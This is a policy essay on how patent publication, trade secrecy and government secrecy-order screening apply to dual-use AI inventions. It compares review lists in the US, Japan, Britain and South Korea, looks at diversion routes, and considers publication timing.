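# Patent disclosure and government notification for sensitive AI inventions

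## What a patent discloses and how AI know-how reaches harmful users

A patent is a time-limited right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. A government grants this right in return for a written description of the invention that anyone may read. Patent systems therefore publish technical knowledge on purpose, and for most inventions this raises little concern. Some artificial intelligence (AI) inventions raise more concern because they are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Software that proposes new drug molecules may also propose poisons, and a program that finds security holes for the people who repair them will find the same holes for attackers. When know-how passes from its intended use to someone who uses it for harm, this is usually called diversion.

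Governments can act on dual-use inventions by changing what patent offices publish and when. They can also ask developers to report sensitive work in confidence, which covers inventions that nobody patents. The effect of either measure depends on how much readers can learn from a patent and how much know-how spreads in other ways.

### The patent bargain

Sidney Wright, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes patents in the standard way, as an exchange in which inventors get exclusivity in return for transparency. The exclusivity is narrower than people tend to assume. A patent lets its owner sue those who copy the invention, but it gives no permission to use the invention, which may still need approval from a drug regulator or an export-control office. A patent also applies only where it is granted. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020),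 a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that a company must apply separately in every country where it wants a patent. But once one patent office has put the description of the invention online, people in every country can learn from it, and the threat of an infringement suit will not deter a reader who is planning a crime.

The description sits in a part of the application called the specification, while separate numbered sentences, called claims, define what the owner may stop others from doing. The specification must enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, a requirement called enablement in American law and sufficiency of disclosure in European law. If the invention is dual-use, a specification that meets this requirement also works as instructions for someone who intends harm. How much an AI specification must contain, and whether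 it must include training data or trained parameters, is disputed.

Suppose a company files a patent application in January 2027. The filing date sets its priority over rival applications, and later deadlines run from it. The patent office keeps the text confidential at first, and in some countries officials may impose a secrecy order, which bars disclosure and stops the patent from issuing. An examiner then checks whether the subject is eligible for a patent and whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Calvin and Leung reported that US examiners initially rejected over 90% of AI applications, many as "abstract ideas", compared with an overall rejection rate of 48%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because applicants often overcome a first rejection by rewording their claims.

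In July 2028, 18 months after filing, the office normally publishes the application, whether or not the examiner has finished. An ordinary application stays out of public view only during this publication delay, so the publication date is the one that matters for diversion. If the examiner refuses the patent in 2029, the company gets no exclusive right, but the description stays public. If the examiner grants it, the company pays renewal fees to keep the patent in force. When Calvin and Leung wrote, a large company in the United States owed $1,600, $3,600 and $7,400 at 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after grant. In January 2047, twenty years after filing, the patent expires and anyone may use the invention.

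The main alternative to a patent is a trade secret, which is valuable information that its owner protects by keeping it secret. Wright notes that a trade secret requires no application or examiner, and that protection can last indefinitely. Courts will help the owner against a thief if the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements. They will not help against someone who independently makes the same invention. Protection ends once the information gets out, whether through a leak or the owner's carelessness.

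### What AI developers choose

A developer with a new AI invention can patent it, publish it, keep it as a trade secret, or release it. Publishing, usually as a research paper, gives up exclusivity but also keeps anyone else from patenting the same idea later. A developer that keeps the invention secret can still sell access to what it makes possible. A release might take the form of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Companies mix these options, often within a single product.

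In 2020, Calvin and Leung found many companies "aggressively patenting AI technologies while sharing them freely". The patents were mostly defensive, because a company that could countersue was less likely to be sued. A Google patent lawyer compared this standoff to mutually assured destruction. The sharing attracted researchers, who wanted to publish, and customers, who might then rent the company's computers. Calvin and Leung sketched three possible futures: open research would continue, patent lawsuits would break out and drive developers into secrecy, or companies would pool their patents. Some of the most prominent developers have since become considerably more secretive, though the reasons lawyers now give for this have little to do with developers suing one another.

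Several prominent AI developers file few patents. The data firm IFI Claims counted 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years before, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). Samsung led the US applications with 682, followed by Google with 671 and Microsoft with 585. OpenAI filed 27, Anthropic filed seven, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek filed none. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) gives similarly low worldwide figures of 35 for OpenAI and eight for Anthropic. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for the field, reports that OpenAI's filings cover product features such as code generation and text editing, but not the underlying model architectures.

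Such counts can include only applications that patent offices have already published, so they miss the latest filings. An empty patent record also does not prove secrecy, since DeepSeek gives away the weights of its models.

*Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the patent law blog Written Description, gives several reasons for companies to keep AI inventions secret rather than patent them. The first is that secrecy is easy, because a company can sell answers from a model without showing anyone the code, training data or weights. Patent applications, by contrast, are published after 18 months, and AI inventions may not be eligible for patents. A patent on an algorithm is also hard to enforce if outsiders cannot work out the algorithm from the product, because the patent's owner can hardly tell when a rival is using it. Finally, US patent law requires a human inventor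 and trade secret law does not, so an invention made entirely by an AI system can be protected only as a trade secret. This will matter more as AI systems do more research.

WIPO still counted 37,808 published patent families in generative AI in 2025 (a family is the set of applications for one invention), about double the year before. Of these, 766 dealt with molecules, genes or proteins. Most are surely harmless, but any dangerous specification would probably be found in this group. Only about 9% of the generative AI families had appeared in two or more jurisdictions, and China accounts for the majority of the total. A patent office in Washington or Munich that wanted to screen such applications before publication would therefore never see most of them.

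### The routes of diversion

Theft is the best publicly documented route, because of one case. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* sets out the evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account. The material described Google's custom AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. Meanwhile Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, then worked on setting up another, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying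 and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, Ding moved the files to a personal computer.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies with links to Ding, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. Ding is appealing too,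 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description is worrying from the standpoint of diversion, because a disorganised thief with an employee's access still took a detailed account of Google's AI infrastructure out of the company over most of a year. But the would-be users were start-ups, Ding got only as far as pitching investors, and the charges did not involve weapons or attacks. The case is good evidence that internal know-how leaks, but it provides little evidence of how often leaks lead to harm.

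Distillation lets someone copy a model without an insider, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against Chinese rivals, and a Polish wire report, Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), adds that the legal status of the practice is less clear than that of ordinary theft. The accusers are interested parties, though the technique itself is well known.

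Employees who leave take their experience with them, even if they take no files. This includes knowledge of which approaches failed, which Wright lists among an AI company's competitive advantages. Calvin and Leung noted that trade secret suits had already been filed over self-driving cars, including one by the Chinese search company Baidu against a former senior executive. Ordinary sales are another route to harmful users. A customer may use a product in a way its maker never intended, or pass hardware on to a buyer who could not have bought it directly. The Next Web judges that enforcement has been most active on hardware, citing a chip-smuggling investigation in Taiwan and US charges over server exports to China.

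No public data seems to exist on how much harm has come through each route, so a ranking has to be based on what each route delivers and what the receiver must still supply. The rough comparison below is for a large modern AI model, and reasonable people could rank several of the routes differently.

| Route | What the receiver gets | What the receiver still needs | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|---|
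| Open weights | A working model, free to modify | Computers to run it | Heavy; nobody can recall a download |
| Theft | Internal designs, code or weights | For designs, money and staff to build from them | Heavy in each case, but few cases are public |
| Copying through outputs | An imitation of the model's abilities | A model to train, computing power, many queries | Heavy, if the accusations hold |
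| Departing staff | Experience, including of failures | An employer with resources | Moderate, and hard to observe |
| Ordinary sale | Use of the product, or the hardware itself | Little, within the seller's limits | Moderate; a seller can cut off an online customer but cannot fetch back a chip |
| Research papers | The method, sometimes with code | Data, computing power, skill | Moderate; there is no 18-month wait |
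| Published patents | The method, in legal prose and 18 months late | Data, computing power, skill | Light |

Patents come last because a description is a small part of what it takes to build a large model. Big Innovation Centre's *When AI Innovation Moves Beyond Intellectual Property* likewise argues that patents may disclose little of practical value compared with data and computing power. The essay offers no measurements, but the filing figures are consistent with its argument, since companies that wanted to protect their most valuable knowledge mostly did not put it in patents.

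### Nerve agent patents in British libraries

The ranking reverses when a harmful user needs only the description, as with some chemical patents. In October 1978 the magazine *New Scientist* discussed how British and foreign patent specifications gave the public information that terrorists could use, and it singled out certain noxious chemicals. The MP Bruce Douglas-Mann raised the article with the government. According to *Patent Office* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the trade minister Clinton Davis replied that British specifications for the most recently patented of these substances had not been freely available at the Patent Office or in public libraries since 1975. He also understood that the British Library had withdrawn the foreign equivalents.

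In July 1979 Douglas-Mann asked the new government what it was doing about specifications for "nerve gases and other toxic substances" in patent libraries. According to Hansard's *Nerve Gases* (1979), the minister replied that libraries had taken certain specifications off their open shelves in previous years, and that he was considering further action with the home affairs, defence and trade ministers.

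The exchanges show that officials were alarmed, but they are not evidence that a terrorist ever worked from a patent. Withdrawing the British specifications from libraries was a poor remedy, because they were already public by the time officials acted and other countries had published equivalents. It did at least inconvenience casual readers. Withdrawing a patent after publication would achieve even less now that patent collections are online and can be downloaded in bulk.

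AI can bring this old problem back in a new form. A patent on a system for designing molecules may disclose both a method, which takes data and computing power to repeat, and worked examples of what the method produced, which a competent chemist might copy without any AI. The low rating for patents in the table covers only the method.

### Reading whole portfolios

A more recent worry is that patents that are harmless individually may reveal too much when combined. IPWatchdog's *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that AI has turned patent databases into a source of intelligence. Software can collect millions of applications through free interfaces and match them with scientific papers, government grants and job advertisements to show, for example, which companies are moving into synthetic biology. Background sections reveal unsolved problems. Lists of inventors show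 where the expertise is, and recruiters have used them to poach engineers. Patent offices assess disclosure one application at a time, so no examiner considers what a whole portfolio reveals.

The mechanism is real, and WIPO's own analysis is a mild example, since it infers from a few dozen filings that OpenAI relies on secrecy and speed. But the article has no data and no case in which a hostile reader gained something that mattered. One commenter, Paul Morgan, wrote that Japanese corporate patent departments were doing this well nearly fifty years ago, so AI has mainly reduced the effort involved. The method also works badly on companies that rarely file, and its information about the rest is at least 18 months old, which is a long time in this field. A reader can learn who is working on what, but much less about how to do it. That could still help someone decide whom to recruit or where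 to steal.

### Publication and secrecy

Publishing an invention informs attackers as well as defenders, but keeping it secret can leave defenders unprepared. If the inventor of a new method for finding software flaws publishes it, both the people who maintain the software and intruders can use it. If the inventor keeps it secret, neither group has it until someone rediscovers it, and if that person is an intruder, the maintainers will face a method they have never heard of.

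The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) faced the choice in the early 1970s, when it prepared a public study of chemical and biological weapons. It decided that better public discussion was worth more than any harm from passing on dangerous knowledge. It reasoned that secrecy in such a field mostly kept the public ignorant, and that "Governments find things out for themselves." That argument is strong when the feared reader is a state with its own laboratories, but much weaker for the reader who worried Parliament in 1978, a terrorist with no laboratory who might find the hard part already done in a library. Whether withholding a document does any good depends largely on which of these readers one has in mind.

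Big Innovation Centre warns against equating secrecy with safety, because outsiders have less chance to check closed systems. Governments are among those outsiders. At least one official sees a patent application before the public does, but officials may never see a trade secret unless the developer reports it in confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic filed 34 US applications between them in 2025, so a government that searched only patent applications for dangerous AI inventions would learn very little about what those two companies had made.

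## Choosing which inventions to review

Security officials cannot read every patent application, so a government needs a rule for deciding which ones they see. It can list technical fields and review whatever falls inside them. It can set a threshold for a measured capability, such as the power of a laser. For AI, it can also set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, as the European Union does for the largest general-purpose models. Or it can rely on inventors to come forward, as American nuclear law does. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone who makes an invention useful for producing atomic energy or bomb-grade material has 180 days to report it, unless a patent application already describes it.

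Patent offices in the United States, Japan, Britain and South Korea mainly use lists of fields to choose which inventions to review. Inventors can find out much more about some of these lists than others.

### The American review list

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) describes two stages of American screening. Patent office staff first ask whether publication "might be detrimental" to national security. If they think so, defence agencies inspect the application and recommend a secrecy order if they decide that publication "would be detrimental". The staff mainly use the Patent Security Category Review List, which they supplement with export-control lists.

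The public can read only an old edition, the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971). It has 22 main groups, with further groups for the space agency NASA. Many entries are predictable, such as guided missiles and chemical warfare agents, but the list also includes inflatable boats and fire-resistant paints. Although the list is organized by field, some entries set capability thresholds, such as lasers above one kilowatt or solar generators more than 20% efficient. Such thresholds become outdated as technology improves, and ordinary rooftop panels now exceed the solar one.

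One entry on the list, under "Computers", covers computer systems "with artificial intelligence capability", but only "where military use is specified". The entry has no date, and the public copy includes amendments as late as 1994, so it may be much newer than the rest of the list. The military-use condition is a serious weakness for dual-use inventions, because an applicant whose system recognises vehicles in photographs, for example, does not need to mention that it could recognise tanks.

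Another group near the end covers any new device or method that may have a military use and has "extraordinary characteristics" beyond the state of the art, even if it appears nowhere else on the list. An alert examiner could use this group to refer almost any important AI invention for review. How often examiners do so is unknown.

Secrecy News (2010) reported that the government had refused to release the edition of the list then in use. After an appeal, the Pentagon released the Department of Defense's *Patent Security Category Review List* (2009) with nearly everything except the group headings blacked out. "Computers" is still a heading, but nobody outside government can tell whether AI is still listed under it.

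### Japan's published fields

Japan had no secrecy system for its own inventors' patent applications from 1948 until May 2024. Sakurai (2025), in *特許出願非公開制度の意義と課題*, a study of the new system, cites a newspaper report about a secret laboratory in South Korea. In 2004, according to the report, international inspectors found a published Japanese patent application on uranium enrichment there, along with signs that the staff had run experiments based on it. This is better evidence of diversion through patents than anything in the British nerve agent affair, although the readers were scientists with a laboratory rather than terrorists.

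Japan now reviews inventions in 25 fields, including uranium enrichment. The government defines each field by codes from the International Patent Classification, a worldwide scheme with more than 70,000 entries. Sakurai says it uses the codes because applicants need to know whether the rules might apply to them and because the patent office has to sort about 300,000 applications a year. Within three months of filing, the office compares an application's codes with the list and normally sends any match to the Cabinet Office for a closer review. In ten of the fields, secrecy could do too much damage to industry, so officials review an invention only if it also meets an extra condition, such as having been made for military use or under a government research contract.

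The Japanese Cabinet Office's official list of 25 fields, *特定技術分野と付加要件*, does not include AI. The nearest field is autonomous control, which counts only if the invention also has a weapons code. Unmanned underwater craft and tamper-resistant computer housings are also listed, both with the extra condition. The 25 fields were still in place in January 2026, according to *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026), by Japan's Expert Council on Economic Security Legislation. Parliament amended the parent Act that June, and AI-driven cyberattacks were among the main topics of debate, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*. The fields are set out in a cabinet order, so the government can change them without a new Act.

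A rule adding AI to the inventions subject to review would be easy to draft, because WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* already matches AI techniques to classification codes. But the rule would cover a very large number of patents, nearly all of which are presumably harmless.

Sakurai worries that nobody can predict which fields new threats will come from, and the historical record supports this. Sakurai traced 1,664 secret patents from Japan's old system and found that only about a fifth were purely for weapons. The largest groups covered subjects such as high-octane petrol and liquid fuel from coal. Sakurai also examined 99 American applications that Japan had kept secret under a treaty and later released. About half were in chemistry, including a DuPont application for a strong fibre that contained no hint of a military use. Yet Japan's current list has only two chemistry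 codes, one for heavy water and one for the contents of gas shells.

South Korea has the same difficulty. Its patent office screens applications against criteria agreed with the defence procurement agency, and it has no power to make an application secret if it falls outside those criteria, even if the agency asks. In August 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Intellectual Property (2026) proposed an amendment to fix this.

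To catch sensitive inventions outside its list of fields, Japan lets inventors in any field ask for a security review, but few do. Four of the 90 applications reviewed in the first eleven months were self-reported, as were five of the 106 reviewed in the following year, according to Sakurai and the Cabinet Office's *2025年度 特許出願の非公開に関する制度における実施状況*. The list would have missed four of these self-reported applications.

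### Secret lists and public lists

The argument for keeping the list secret is that foreign governments could use a public one to learn which technologies worry the Pentagon and at what level of performance, and evasive applicants could learn which words to leave out. This is a decent reason to hide thresholds, but not broad fields, since anyone can guess that the American military cares about missiles. The Pentagon marked the 2009 edition "For Official Use Only", which is not a classification level, and justified the redactions as protecting internal deliberations.

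The secrecy can leave inventors unaware that their work is sensitive. Nestor, in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), points out that the standard American application form has a box about secrecy orders, but that neither the form nor the regulation it cites explains what might threaten national security. Private inventors receive about 15 new orders a year, and may have had no idea that their work was sensitive. Nestor also argues that American law has become more generous to inventors who publish before they file. Inventors who don't know that an invention is sensitive may publish it first, and a secrecy order cannot undo the publication. The problem is probably worse in AI than in most fields, because AI researchers routinely post papers as soon as they have a result.

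Japanese applicants are willing to pay for certainty. In the first eleven months they made 1,305 paid requests to check whether they could file an invention abroad, and they made another 922 the following year. But a closed public list also clears every invention outside it, so a Japanese inventor whose AI method falls in none of the 25 fields can file abroad immediately.

Britain uses a compromise. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Technology prejudicial to national security or public safety* (2008) gives inventors a partly redacted list, describes it as "a guideline only", and invites anyone who is unsure to get in touch. This seems the best of the three models for AI because inventors would know roughly what to ask about, while officials could keep exact thresholds secret and still review inventions that nobody foresaw.

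### Three test cases

Three examples of dual-use inventions are a model that designs drug molecules, a method for training any AI model at a tenth of the usual cost, and a tool that finds flaws in software.

| Trigger | Drug-discovery model | Cheaper training method | Flaw-finding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of fields | Catches it if the text mentions weapons agents | Misses it, unless an examiner uses a catch-all | Mostly misses it |
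| Measured capability | Works, if officials can test the model | Nothing to test yet | Works, but the threshold ages quickly |
| Computing power | Probably misses it, since such models can be small | Misses it, and the threshold itself loses value | Misses a tool built on someone else's model |
| Inventor's judgement | Well informed, little incentive to report | Importance clear, harmful uses less so | Well informed, but might report every security product |

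The training method is the hardest case. Its specification need not mention any use, so the American entry on AI does not apply, and Japan has no code for it. A capability test needs a finished model, but this invention is a way of making models, and the danger depends on what other people train with it. A threshold based on computing power could miss the method, because the inventor might demonstrate it in a small experiment far below the threshold. The method would also make the threshold less effective. Once others adopt it, they could build a model of a given ability with a tenth of the computing power, so models that used to exceed the threshold would fall below it. The inventor is the person most likely to understand how much the method matters, but may sincerely see it as a way to save electricity.

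A better trigger for methods might be the size of the claimed improvement. Applicants have good reason to advertise savings, and the American catch-all already singles out applications that give performance data. A government could ask to see any training method with a claimed saving above some factor. Applicants would soon leave the number out, so the patent office would have to ask for it on the filing form.

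A specialist with access to the drug-discovery model could check fairly easily whether it also proposes poisons, but a patent office receives only a description of the model. American agencies get early access to the frontier models they designate under an executive order of June 2026, though a small company's chemistry model is unlikely to be among them.

Flaw-finding tools are easier to measure, because officials can count the serious and previously unknown flaws that a tool finds in real programs. Lists of fields are a poor way to identify these tools. Japan's guidelines mention cyberspace as an area of concern, but the only computer-security classification code among the 25 fields concerns physical housings. The American list has long entries on cryptography and secure communications, both natural interests of the National Security Agency, but these entries fit software flaws poorly.

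No single trigger handles all three cases. A sensible order would be to use broad fields to pick out AI applications, ask their inventors a few specific questions, and then run capability tests only on the few applications where the answers cause concern.

### False alarms and misses

Any such screen has to find a very small number of sensitive applications among a great many harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, an office receives 600,000 applications a year, of which 60 are sensitive, and its screen catches 90% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The office flags 54 sensitive applications and about 6,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a specialist needs a day to review each flagged application, the office will need about 27 specialists working full time all year.

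A second screen with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged applications, removes most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first screen's. It keeps about 49 of the 54 sensitive applications and only 60 of the 6,000 harmless ones. However, 11 sensitive applications are published, six missed by the first screen and five by the second.

IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) describes a court motion by the union that put the actual US total at about 50 secrecy orders a year from 600,000 applications. The 49 above came from chosen numbers, so its closeness to this total is a coincidence. An order shows only that an agency wanted secrecy, and there is no public count of the sensitive inventions that got through.

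The union also claimed in its motion that 25 examiners do the screening as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application. Even at two minutes each, 600,000 applications would take 20,000 hours, or 800 hours per examiner, which is a lot for a side duty. The union was trying to show that security work is a minor part of the office's job, so it may have understated the amount of screening. An examiner who can spot a missile in two minutes could hardly work out in that time what a new training method makes possible.

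Japan's first screen is far narrower than the imaginary one. Sakurai estimates that it sent about 0.06% of domestic applications to review in the first year. The Cabinet Office had made none of the 196 referred applications secret by March 2026. All of them may have been false alarms, but an applicant who learns that a secrecy decision is coming can withdraw the application first, so a few may have contained inventions that warranted secrecy.

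The favourable two-screen result depends on the screens making independent errors. If 20 of the 60 sensitive applications describe general AI methods, and both screens look for signs of military use, neither flags those 20. The two screens still keep about 32 of the other 40, so about 28 sensitive applications reach publication instead of 11. Officials would not notice, because a missed application looks the same as a harmless one. The screens can also share false alarms. If both flag applications containing the word "target", which in drug research usually means a protein, the second screen will correct few of the first one's mistakes.

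A third screen of the same kind would not recover the missing 20. The office would need a reader who looks for something else, such as an AI specialist who ignores military language and asks what a skilled person could newly do with the invention. That reader would also have to see applications that the first screen did not flag, since reviewing only flagged applications cannot correct a miss.

### Screening by AI

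AI could plausibly be this other reader. Patent offices already use machine learning to assign classification codes and to find earlier patents that resemble a new application. Japan's first stage mostly compares codes with a list, so much of it could be automated today. These tools can recognise what an invention is about, but judging what someone could do with it is a different skill.

A language model can read every page of every application, including worked examples that a hurried examiner would skip. It can also reread all unpublished applications when officials change their criteria. In the illustrative office, a screen that still caught 90% of sensitive applications but cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would flag 600 harmless applications instead of 6,000, few enough for specialists to review properly.

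Training such a system on past secrecy orders would be a mistake, because there are few of them and they reflect decades of concern with weapons and military hardware. The software would miss the same kinds of inventions that examiners miss, and do so more consistently. Written criteria about harmful uses would be a better starting point. Applicants could still run their drafts through a similar model and reword them until they were no longer flagged, which is another reason to keep some people reading applications directly. The office would also have to run the system on its own secure computers, because spies would want to steal unpublished applications.

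Officials would learn more about how well the screening software works by planting test applications than by having experts read a random sample of the applications it passed. In the illustrative office, only six of the roughly 594,000 unflagged applications are sensitive, so a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none, and the software would appear to have missed nothing. Some test applications could be based on old secret patents, and AI specialists could write others that describe dangerous methods in innocent language. Officials would then count how many the software and the human examiners each catch.

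## Setting the date of disclosure

Screening works best if officials see an invention before everyone else does. Whether they do depends on three dates a government can change: when the inventor must notify an official, when the public may read the description, and when anyone may use or sell the invention.

Patent law generally lets inventors decide when to tell the government about an invention, or whether to tell it at all, because nobody has to file an application. The 180-day deadline for atomic inventions is a rare exception. The public can normally read an application 18 months after filing. Patent law sets no date for use or sale, so a company can start selling as soon as it has a working product, unless another regulator objects.

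The order of use, sale and publication also matters. If buyers can work out an invention by taking the product apart, withholding the description after sales begin achieves little. A company that sells answers from a model over the internet reveals much less, so sales could begin years before publication. For a tool that finds software flaws, a government might want software maintainers to use it first and fix the worst flaws before general sale and publication.

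### Papers that come out before the application

When two people independently make the same invention, almost every country gives the patent to whoever files first. The United States gave it to the first to invent until 2013, when the first-to-file rule in the America Invents Act of 2011 took effect. First-to-file rules encourage inventors to file early, which helps security reviewers because they see inventions sooner. Reviewers even screen provisional applications, which hold a filing date for a year.

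An inventor who publishes before filing can lose the right to a patent, because the invention is no longer new. Some countries allow a grace period for filing after publication, which lasts a year in the United States. Suppose a researcher posts a paper on a training method in March 2027 and applies for an American patent in February 2028. The paper does not count against the application, but the method has already been public for eleven months when security reviewers first see it.

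Nestor argues that the America Invents Act made this more likely. The grace period now covers use and sale abroad as well as in the United States. It also protects inventors who publish early against anyone who later discloses the same thing independently, which Nestor calls almost an incentive to disclose.

The gap in security review is real, but it is much older than the Act. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public an encryption method, now called RSA after their initials, and applied for an American patent that December. The old law gave them a year after disclosure to apply, as the new one would. Nestor also quotes the director of the National Security Agency, who said in 1979 that an inventor who went straight to a journal would have faced "no question of a secrecy order". The old law was more lenient about use and sale abroad, which did not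 count against an American patent however long ago they had happened. The argument is stronger on protection against later independent disclosures, since a rival's paper can now ruin an application even if the applicant made the invention first.

Nestor gives no count of sensitive inventions that became public this way, and illustrates the problem with an imaginary weapon, the Death Widget 5000. She considers the objection that China and some European countries have much stricter grace periods, so inventors who want patents there have to file before they publish. RSA's inventors published first, so they could not get patents in much of the world. She replies that a safeguard should not depend on inventors being well advised, because some disclose by accident and others do so on purpose.

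The concern about the grace period is fair, but the remedies have problems. Nestor thinks abolishing the grace period for everyone would be "absolutely devastating" for inventors, and secrecy orders on private inventors affect fewer than 0.003% of applications. She also considers removing it only for inventions that could receive a secrecy order, but says this would not be even remotely fair unless the government also published a usable version of its review list. Even a published list would give AI inventors poor warning, because general training methods are hard to classify by field.

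Removing the grace period would only ensure that inventors file before they publish. An American inventor could still file on Monday and post the paper on Tuesday, because nothing forbids publication until a secrecy order arrives. If officials need 30 days to review an application, the law has to require inventors to wait 30 days between filing and publication. The natural penalty for publishing sooner is loss of the patent, but that won't deter developers who don't want one.

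### What happened when America began publishing at 18 months

Before November 2000, the US patent office kept every application secret until it granted the patent, which by then took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that failed. When Congress proposed publishing applications 18 months after filing, 26 Nobel laureates signed a letter to the Senate warning that this would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. Congress passed the American Inventors Protection Act anyway.

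Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used the change as a natural experiment. They took 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 and matched each to its European "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. Europe published applications at 18 months throughout, so the change affected only the American patents. If these gained citations relative to their twins after November 2000, earlier publication was the likely cause. In the working paper, they put the law's effect at about two years' earlier publication, and in the journal version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) at about a year and a half.

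After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations over the ten years following disclosure, compared with their twins. The gain was 5.7% over five years, and over three years they received fewer. The paper attributes the weak early figures to the extra attention patents attract when they are granted, since the count for older patents started at grant. The time from filing to the first, third, fifth or seventh citation also fell by 25% to 29%, or about eight or nine months for the first citation. Some of this reduction is automatic, because people cannot cite an application before they can read it.

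Hegde and colleagues also measured how much each patent overlapped with later ones in its field. Moderately related patents became more alike, as expected if inventors were borrowing ideas. The most similar patents moved slightly apart, which they take as a sign that inventors who could see a rival's application stopped duplicating it. Companies in fields that had long publication delays also increased their research spending. The laureates' fears look misplaced, at least for the average invention, and keeping all AI patent applications secret for longer would probably slow useful research.

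There is no comparable evidence on attackers, because they do not file patents that cite their sources. But people used the know-how sooner because they could read it sooner, and that does not depend on their motives. An attacker who lacks only a description probably gains about as much from earlier publication as a rival does. Two further results make this more worrying. Earlier publication had a larger effect in fields where more applicants chose secrecy when they could. And *Forced Out of the Closet* (Johnson and Popp, 2003) found that major inventions take longest to examine, so the 18-month rule brings their publication forward the most.

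The American publication date mattered even though Europe had already published the same inventions, probably because inventors did not search foreign collections very well. When Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins instead, the time to the first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins in a comparable analysis. The effect was very small for applications filed through the international system, which publishes everything in one place. So a foreign language and an unfamiliar database used to delay readers. Machine translation and AI search must have removed much of that delay, which means a government gains less today by withholding a document that another country publishes.

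Applicants in the United States can still avoid publication at 18 months if they give up foreign patents on the invention. The patent office then keeps the application secret until grant. Applicants chose this option for 8.6% of the successful applications filed in the first three years of the new system. It can delay disclosure considerably, since half of all applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months to issue, and a tenth took more than 61.

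A government could ask inventors of sensitive AI methods to make this request voluntarily. Many would lose little by agreeing, since few generative AI inventions are filed in more than one jurisdiction. However, the length of the delay would depend on the examiner's workload rather than on how dangerous the invention is. In the sample, 17% of patents issued within 18 months of filing, and the request would not delay disclosure in such cases.

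### Eighteen months in AI

AI models can improve substantially in the 18 months between a patent filing and its publication. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, measures progress by the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length now doubles about every 3.6 months, which makes five doublings, or a 32-fold increase, in 18 months. If the best model can do a one-hour task when an inventor files, its successors should manage tasks of about 32 hours by the time the patent office publishes.

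The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although one kind of systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the 18-month change between about 23-fold and 47-fold. The trend also may not continue.

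These figures measure what the best models can do, not how many people know how to build them. A company could double its model's task length by spending more on computers, without anyone outside learning anything. It could also discover an important method that spreads within weeks through a paper or a departing engineer, with no immediate effect on the trend. So a 32-fold change does not mean 32 times as many people can use a given invention.

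Fast progress in AI can make a delayed patent description either less or more dangerous. The method may be obsolete by the time anyone reads it, in which case publication does little harm. But readers will also have much better AI tools, which may supply missing code or explain a step the inventor left vague. The better tools matter most for inventions that do not become obsolete, such as a method for making a toxic chemical.

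Open-weight models give a better idea of how quickly an ability becomes available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a lag of 93 days. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

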